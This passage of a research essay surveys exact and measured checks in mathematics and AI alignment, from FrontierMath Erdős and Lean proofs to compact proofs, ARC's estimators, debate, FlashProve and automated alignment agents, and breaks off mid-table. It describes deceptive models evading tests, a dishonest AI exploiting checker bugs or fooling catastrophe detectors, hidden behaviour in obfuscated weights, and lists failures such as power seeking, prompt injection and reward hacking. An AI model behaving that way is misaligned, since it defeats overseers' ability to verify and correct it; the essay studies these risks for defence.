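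They designed FrontierMath Erdős, a test on 68 open conjectures, to fill these gaps. Bloom chose the conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which can cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. The model works without human help or internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A conjecture counts as solved only if Comparator accepts a proof or disproof, and the benchmark's results include every failure.

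| Model | Conjectures solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. The five solutions that GPT-6 Astra eventually reached, after repeated attempts with larger budgets, cost more than $44,000 each on average. It solved one problem in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. An announcement that listed only the five solutions would have omitted these costs and success rates.

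GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture during the benchmark run, but the score excludes this result because the attempt cost $405 and the score measures what a model can do for $300. The disproof is still as valid as the other two solutions, since its cost doesn't affect whether it is correct.

The scores are for the models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested in August, and the problems have been solved quickly since then. By October 29, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, and many of them came from OpenAI's October release.

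### Novelty and importance

A checker whose verdict depends only on the candidate can't determine whether the candidate is new. If someone translates a correct proof from an old journal into Lean, the kernel will accept it just as it would an original one.

This gap embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, explains that the model had found existing answers on the internet. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers withdrew the claim after criticism from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but a list of open problems records only what its editor knows, and a proof checker cannot correct it.

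Three months later, people were more careful about Erdős problem 728. It asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The problem needs some restriction on a and b to rule out easy answers, but the website's wording was vague about which restriction Erdős had meant. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had produced. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), members of the website's forum decided that the proof answered only one reading of the question and called it a partial result. Barreto then asked the AI systems to prove the version the members had settled on, and they did so by January 6.

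A forum member, who had often found earlier solutions to problems supposedly solved by AI, then looked for one to this problem and found none. But Carl Pomerance, who had published related work in 2015, said that a small change to his own argument should give a similar result, and soon wrote it up. The theorem seems to have been new, but the method was close to an existing one. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is new, so its output would have been the same if the forum member had found the theorem in a paper from 1975.

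Importance needs human judgement as well. Bloom calls his choice of the 68 conjectures very personal and subjective. He required that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and he notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and had fairly routine solutions. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the disproof of the conjecture about points in a plane the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, and within weeks people had substantially improved the result. Mathematicians could see the proof's importance from this later work, which did not exist when the proof first passed a check.

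### Understanding

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method along the way. The medalists don't deny that AI can now solve major open problems, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that they also fear for the human culture of mathematics if companies mass-produce proofs.

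Tao, who signed the declaration, had given a fuller version of the argument a month earlier. For centuries, solving problems went together with developing theories, training students and building a community, so mathematicians could use one as a sign of the others. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, suggests that this will not last if companies pursue solutions alone. Tao divides the route from an open problem to established knowledge into five stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly, and then other mathematicians have to absorb it and work it into the subject's standard theory. Lean speeds up verification, which moves the delay to the later stages. Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if Lean has accepted the proof.

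In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, so verified machine proofs give them more to build on. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but says universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produced. Doğan thinks mathematicians should reform those incentives before blaming machines for responding to them.

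Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Holden and Lu used FunSearch's cap set without needing to know why the search had found it. But a person who wants to extend a result usually needs to know why it is true, as the disproof that went over budget shows. It concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1931, which asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction for suitable n.

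The proof doesn't show how large n must be to get below, say, a tenth of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom think someone could work this out from the proof with a little more effort, but that requires following the argument. While trying to follow it, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, regular arrangements of points in space, and found that version more natural. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release called it "The beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*), so they seem to expect a lot of such work.

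AI may help with the later stages too. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician and writer David Bessis warns that people may learn very little from proofs that only a machine can read. François Charton of Axiom replies that software can translate Lean back into ordinary mathematics. Sothanaphan did this for problem 728, using ChatGPT to draft a readable version of Aristotle's proof, then checking all of it by hand and rewriting much of it. Lean could not check whether the new version was any clearer.

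### How trust moved and shrank

In all of these cases, people no longer needed to trust the producer of the result, but they still had to trust other people and software. Anyone who accepts an evaluator's score trusts whoever wrote the evaluator. Anyone who accepts a Lean proof trusts the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox, and whoever matched the formal statement to the question. Epoch AI says that Lean surely contains bugs, though it expects false acceptances to be extremely rare.

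For a single Lean proof, let a be the chance that the formal statement doesn't mean what its readers think it means, and let b be the chance that the checker passes an invalid proof. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is then at most

a + b.

If a is 1 in 50 and b is 1 in 10,000, the total is 2.01%, and nearly all of it comes from misreading the statement. Neither a nor b measures the producer's honesty, but a capable and dishonest producer could increase b by searching for a bug in the kernel, and could increase a if it wrote the statement itself.

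The trust that remains covers much less material than trust in a producer would. Five models made 340 attempts at the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, but people had to review only the 68 statements, 50 of which came from a library that other mathematicians also use. Nobody had to read the 338 failed attempts or judge whether the two successful arguments were convincing. Another hundred models could try the same problems without adding any statements to review.

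People can also separately test each part they still have to trust. They can check a proof with a second kernel, try an evaluator on a case with a known answer, or ask another expert to read the statement. A model's honesty is much harder to test, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

It also matters when the statement was written. Whoever wrote the statement of a 1931 conjecture in August 2026 might have made a mistake, but could not have designed the mistake to suit a proof that did not yet exist. This protection disappears when one AI system writes both, as OpenAI's model did for the ten results the company announced that month. The kernel still guarantees that the proof matches the statement, but readers have to examine the statement as the work of a producer they don't trust.

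## Alignment quantities that can be computed or proved exactly

The argument for using automatic checks in alignment depends on its third premise, that important alignment research meets the conditions for accepting a result from an untrusted producer. The best candidates are results that a program can check exactly, as it can check a cap set. Researchers have proved limits on the errors of small networks, estimated how networks behave from their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and proved theorems about oversight schemes and the software that runs a model.

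### Running every input

The simplest exact check on a model is to try everything. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each one read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The number of possible inputs is

64⁴ = 16,777,216.

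Running each model on every possible input took about 140 trillion operations per model. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. This score is exact, and anyone who has the weights can repeat the check.

Suppose instead that a model reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible inputs is then

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000.

If a network has 10^5,000 possible inputs, a computer that had tested a trillion a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^30 of them. If testers tried a million random inputs and none failed, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in a million, but that would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion requests. This bound would also apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. An exact claim about all 10^5,000 inputs requires a proof that uses the network's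 structure to deal with many inputs at once.

### Proved bounds

According to Gross and colleagues, most work on proving properties of neural networks concerns *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the output. For example, a proof might establish that a network still recognises one photograph of a stop sign when every pixel gets up to 1% brighter or darker, but it would not cover any other photograph.

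One way to prove this is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The resulting range always contains every possible output, but it can be much too wide. Suppose a network makes two copies of a number x between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. A program that records only the range of each copy, and not the fact that the copies are equal, concludes that the output is between −1 and 1. If ten further layers each doubled the width of the range, the final range would be 1,024 times as wide.

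Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee about all inputs to a particular trained model, so they first used mechanistic interpretability, a kind of reverse engineering, to work out how their models found the largest number. The models gave each number a weight that grew by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up in size, and then copied the number with the most weight. For example, if the largest number is 50 and the next is 45, then 50 gets about 480 times as much weight.

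The researchers used this explanation to write shorter proofs. Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type, and a run of that program on one model's weights.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Work grows with the cube of the vocabulary | 34 million | 95.3% |
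| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row relies on the model computing its output from a weighted average over the four numbers, so that a mixed input lies between simpler ones. For the input 7, 12, 50, 30, the simpler inputs also have 50 as the largest number and 30 as the last, but use at most one other value from the original, as in 7, 7, 50, 30 or 12, 50, 12, 30. If the model answers 50 for all of these, it must also answer 50 for the mixed input. This leaves the program fewer than 200,000 cases to check. The program counts every input that the argument does not cover as an error, so the proved accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

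The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst about the remaining error. Each approximation is good by itself, but Gross and colleagues could not show that the small errors tend to cancel, so the proof had to allow for them combining in the most harmful way. When the team approximated several parts separately, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some versions of the proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

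The network's structure is a bigger obstacle to such proofs than the number of inputs. The computation in the 95.3% proof grows roughly as v³k², where v is the vocabulary size and k is the input length. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10^21 steps, which a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would finish in 12 days. But the proof applies only to a network with a single layer of one simple type. Language models have dozens of layers with several kinds of component, and nobody knows how to keep the errors from compounding across them.

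In a compact proof, the program that computes the bound is sound for any weights, so a wrong explanation can only make the bound weaker. This is the most important property for work by an untrusted AI, because a dishonest AI could waste people's time with a bad explanation but could not use one to prove that a poor model was accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers have since used this property to grade interpretability work by giving an explanation to a verifier and measuring how tight the bound is and how long the proof is. The paper names two later studies that used the method.

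The guarantee does not yet show that even these tiny models are safe. With a proved accuracy of 95.3%, the model might be wrong on about 790,000 inputs, although it actually makes closer to 13,000 errors. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so a model that behaves badly only when it reads one particular phrase could have almost perfect accuracy.

### Estimates from a network's weights

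Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for estimates that are right in typical cases instead of worst-case bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has made such estimates its main line of research.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts from a program C, which labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x that the model will receive is then the probability of a catastrophe. If that probability is tiny, sampling is hopeless. Suppose that C reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds once in a million inputs. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the three are independent can estimate the probability as

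10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

That takes about three million samples, a million or so for each condition. Waiting for the catastrophe itself to appear would take about 10^18.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from how the network works, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones already tried. ARC has no formal definition of the term. For example, suppose a single unit receives a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outputs the number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. Estimating the average only by running the unit on random inputs would take more than a million of them to bring the typical error down to 0.0005.

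In a larger network, the numbers that reach the later layers are correlated and no longer follow a perfect bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by keeping a list of summary statistics for each layer. The list starts with averages and correlations, then adds terms that measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's list from the previous layer's list. A longer list usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

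Wu and colleagues tested the method on multilayer perceptrons, basic networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, with 256 units per layer and random weights. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for units with polynomial formulas and any fixed depth, one version of the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. They expect this to hold more generally.

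The method did particularly well on rare events. With a budget enough for only 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling on the same budget would usually produce no such event, so the estimated probability would be zero.

In 2025 ARC had reported similar success with other random objects, such as the region where many randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. Estimates for these problems are easy to score automatically. Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs, took the average as the truth, and compared the estimates with it. The score is measured rather than exact, but with so many samples its error is negligible. An AI agent could use this score to search for better estimators, much as AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. This method doesn't work for the events ARC cares about most, which are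 too rare to appear even in 17 billion samples. For those, people would have to rely on theorems.

A random network does nothing useful, so its average output doesn't matter for safety. Results for trained networks are much more limited. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made partial progress on a network with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a very small network. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. Estimates based on the model's internal activity were better than plain sampling, but worse than a method that deliberately samples the inputs most likely to produce that output.

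The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes what else the plan needs. ARC must find the structure that training puts into a network and pass it to the estimator as advice, but ARC says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of such structure. It must also handle real inputs for which no formula exists, such as the questions people put to a chatbot, and define good behaviour mathematically.

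ARC does not require the estimator to verify the advice, so false advice could make a dangerous model look safe. Compact proofs avoid this problem. If an untrusted AI wrote the advice, people would again have to judge whether to trust its producer. To avoid this, ARC would have a fixed algorithm build up the advice while the model is training. Watching the training also matters because a network's weights could be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If someone did this to a network's weights, no analysis of the finished weights would find what was hidden in them. The method is therefore suited to models whose training the developer has observed from the start.

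Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, estimates in *returning to arc* that the centre has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He points out that anyone can run GPT-5.6 on randomly generated mathematics problems to measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that figure from how the model works.

### Complete explanations of large models

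Compact proofs and ARC's estimates both rely on an explanation of the network, so they depend on how well anyone can explain a large one. Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed for years to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret, but on December 3, 2026, it announced a change of course. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic uses them in its monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

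Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. By contrast, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread early evidence as showing hopeless tangles.

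If Cammarata is right, people could explain far more of a model than they do now. But a proof would also have to control how the leftover errors combine, which Gross and colleagues could not do even in one-layer models they understood fairly well.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Explanations of a trained network are hard to check because nobody has the correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and see whether it recovers the program.

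*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the general form of a common test, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and someone claims it adds a and b first. The inputs 1, 2, 3 should then give an intermediate sum of 3, and the inputs 4, 5, 6 an intermediate sum of 9. If the claim is right, copying the activity that holds this sum from the second run into the first should make the network output 12, which is 9 plus the first run's c of 3. There are 1,000 possible inputs and so 1,000,000 ordered pairs of runs. A computer can try them all, so the share of correct predictions can be computed exactly.

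A false explanation can still get a perfect score. For example, the network might really add b and c first, while the tester picks out the activity that holds a and b separately, before any adding. Copying that activity from the second run gives 4 + (5 + 3), which is also 12. The explanation passes every test although the network never computes a + b. Researchers who built the network themselves know this and can improve the test, for example by allowing the copied activity to hold only one number.

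These checks are exact and take little compute, so people could let an untrusted AI search for methods that pass them. Passing shows that a method works on the kinds of networks people know how to build. Training may produce other kinds of mechanisms, so people would still have to measure and judge how well the method works on trained networks.

### Theorems about debate

Some alignment proposals are procedures, so mathematicians can prove theorems about them without examining any model. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides who won.

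Suppose one debater claims to know the total of a million invoices, and the other says the figure is wrong. The first must give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the judge checks that the two add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the second debater picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, and 20 additions by the judge, one invoice is left. The judge compares it with the amount claimed, and it is the only invoice the judge has to read. A competent opponent can always expose a false total this way, but no opponent can defeat a true one if its defender gives correct subtotals throughout.

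Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any question that a computer could settle with limited memory, even if the calculation would take far longer than the judge has. But the honest debater might need unrealistic computing power, so in 2023 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras designed a version in which an honest debater with a reasonable amount of computing power can win against a dishonest one with vastly more. Google DeepMind has published a Lean proof of a theorem from this work, so at least one alignment result has passed the same kind of check as AlphaProof's proofs.

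The theorems hold for models of any size, but only if their assumptions are true. Debate works in the invoice example because the honest debater can recalculate any subtotal, so it always knows which half is wrong. In an argument about whether a drug is safe, a debater may be confident that the other side's long case contains an error but be unable to find it. Debate also requires the judge to get the last small step right and training to produce debaters that play well. Lean cannot check whether these conditions hold, because they depend on people and trained models.

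### The software around a model

A developer that does not trust a model can limit what it can do, for example by running it in a sandbox that blocks internet access or by requiring a person's approval before a command runs. These limits are ordinary software, and a proof that the sandbox never opens a network connection holds whether or not the model inside it is aligned.

AI has made proofs of this type much easier to produce, as Google DeepMind's work on Signal with AlphaProof Code also shows. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Gross and Agrawal, who led the work on compact proofs, co-wrote it. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs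 to Verify 123 Open Source*).

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example closer to alignment. Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, the company's software for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But they say it does not establish that the code is correct, because an AI had also done most of the work on the specification and the formal model of the program. They think the difficult part is now deciding what to prove.

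Cryptography can also prove that an answer came from the model the provider claims to have used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. The provider can then attach to each answer a short zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it, without revealing them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so an answer that normally needs a second of computing would need more than a minute.

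FlashProve works at a far larger scale than compact proofs because it covers one run at a time and needs no explanation of the network. A company could use it to prove to a regulator that it is running the model that passed an evaluation. The proof would be equally valid if that model had a fault the evaluation missed.

### The case for guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that proofs should become central to AI safety. They write that society already holds critical infrastructure to strict standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence. They think it plausible that AI systems can have such guarantees and remain competitive.

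"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world that the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin and food. The specification might be that blood sugar stays above 3.9 millimoles per litre, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. The verifier would check a proof that the pump's doses keep it there for every patient and meal that the equations cover.

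The equations may be wrong for a patient with a fever, and the guarantee would then not apply. Engineers can allow wide ranges for the uncertain quantities and add a monitor that switches to a simpler backup when readings fall outside those ranges. These are familiar engineering methods, but they make the pump more cautious and the proof harder.

Specifications are harder to write for a general assistant, because harm and honesty have no equivalent of 3.9. Suppose a developer defines honesty as never stating anything false. A program could test this against a list of known facts, but an assistant that has deleted a user's files could still answer a question about them with "I made a backup of the folder this morning", which may be true and still mislead the user into assuming the files are safe. A definition that ruled this out would have to refer to what the assistant knows and what the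 user will conclude, and nobody can yet write either in Lean. ARC concedes in its post that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well.

A developer can prove a narrower property, such as that an agent never runs a command without permission, and leave honesty to other methods. Such properties are useful, and may be most of what people need in infrastructure. But for an assistant that advises people or does research, much of the risk comes from what it does with the permissions it has.

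Another approach is to define harm with a program, as ARC does with its catastrophe detector. The detector may itself consist of AI systems that investigate each output, and the probability that it reports a catastrophe is a well-defined number, though only a proxy for actual harm. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, and an exact calculation would then give false assurance. ARC has a separate line of research on this problem, which it has mostly put aside while it works on explanations.

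A more ambitious approach defines good behaviour as whatever the user would approve of after learning more. In its post, ARC favours a version of this, but says the main problem is that an AI could earn approval either by making things better or by influencing the user to think they are better. A specification has to distinguish between the two.

None of these replies formally defines honesty, but they show that the objection counts against some guarantees much more than others. It barely affects the insulin pump, where doctors agreed on a threshold before anyone considered a proof. For a research assistant, it leaves most of what people worry about outside the specification. The largest exact results so far likewise concern software and cryptography, while those about a model's behaviour are still limited to very small networks.

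| Quantity | How exact it is | Scale reached | What separates it from a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on every input | Exact | 16.8 million inputs | Larger models have far too many inputs, and accuracy is not safety |
| Robustness around one input | Proved bound, often loose | One input and small changes to it | Covers no other inputs |
| Accuracy bound from a compact proof | Proved bound that loosens as the proof gets shorter | One-layer models that read four tokens | Errors compound in deeper networks, and an average can hide rare failures |
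| Average output estimated from weights | Estimate, with theorems about its typical error | Random networks with 256 units per layer, ahead of sampling at two and four hidden layers | Needs learned structure, real inputs and a definition of catastrophe |
| Recovery of a built-in mechanism | Exact if every test is run | Small constructed networks | Trained networks may work differently |
| Correct outcome of a debate | Theorem, partly checked in Lean | Any size, under its assumptions | Depends on the judge, the training and whether errors can be located |
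| Properties of surrounding software | Exact for the specification | 123 libraries | Does not cover harm through permitted actions |
| Which model produced an answer | Cryptographic proof | 400 billion parameters | Identifies the model without assessing it |

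## Alignment scores that can only be measured

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is honest, or that it will ignore an instruction hidden in a web page, so researchers test how a model behaves and count the results. In 2026, two projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme let AI agents search for training methods that improve these counts. The setup closely follows AlphaEvolve, but the agents submit a trained model's outputs for scoring, and every score is measured rather than proved.

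### A weak teacher and a strong student

The project by Wen and colleagues is about weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become better than people at some task, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. To study this now, researchers use a small model in place of the people and a larger model in place of the more capable AI. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak teacher and the roughly eight times larger Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies is better.

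Each score takes four steps:

1. The researchers train the teacher on pairs of replies, using the correct answers.
2. The teacher labels new pairs and gets some of them wrong.
3. An agent devises a way to train the student from these labels, without seeing the correct answers.
4. The agent sends the student's answers on a set of test pairs to a remote service, which holds the correct answers and returns a score.

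The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy on the test pairs. The ceiling is the accuracy that the same student reaches when the researchers train it on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With these figures, a PGR of 0.97 would mean an accuracy of 79.4%, not 97%.

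Researchers can calculate PGR only for tasks where they know the correct answers, but weak-to-strong supervision matters most for tasks where nobody knows them. Someone therefore has to judge whether a method that works despite a small model's mistakes would also work despite people's mistakes.

### What nine agents achieved

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own sandbox, and they shared code and findings. The researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best result was almost three times the human figure, according to Anthropic, instead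 of more than four times.

The comparison favours the agents, because they started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers, so their search used the test pairs and the best score is probably somewhat inflated. Tests on other tasks give better evidence that the methods work.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, where the task was to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

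They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score on a held-out test by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives reply B an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher prefers reply A. If the teacher is right about 70% of pairs like this one, the chance that B is better is

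(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

so the method leans towards B despite the teacher. It trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's answers to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and repeats. If the strong model has no opinion and starts at 50%, the same formula gives B only 30%, and the method just repeats what the teacher said. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4, whose preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, by making the model choose A or B in a single token.

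According to Wen and colleagues' full account, the method tested in this trial scored 0.78 on the chat task, though Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. How the 0.97 method would do in production is therefore still unknown.

### Ten failures and a score that needs all its parts

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents the broader task of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each kind of misbehaviour also had a benchmark that the agents never saw.

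| Failure | What the model does | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief | Conversations in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Text games kept out of the search |
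| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Judging whether summaries match their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under European data protection law |
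| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote a program that trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, then submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agent could not use benchmark questions, or training text from itself or any larger model.

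The target model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but if a document said it was Sydney and a user asked the model to continue the text, it often continued as if that were true. The agent with the best method against deception built pairs of passages that were the same except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained the model to correct the false statement and to carry on from the true one. The pairing was meant to stop the model from learning to contradict everything it read.

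Each failure had three to five benchmarks that counted towards the search score. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% after it, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the *geometric mean* of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on the third. The ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is

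(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 32%.

If the third benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the whole score is zero. Chen and colleagues chose this score so that an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

### Results outside the search

For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Gains on the hidden benchmarks held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Progress during the search varied a lot. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on its search benchmarks, while the best sycophancy method closed 26%.

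Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading method to test further, so they treat separate behavioural audits as the real test. They ran the audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user, invents a tempting situation and talks to the target model. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

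For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
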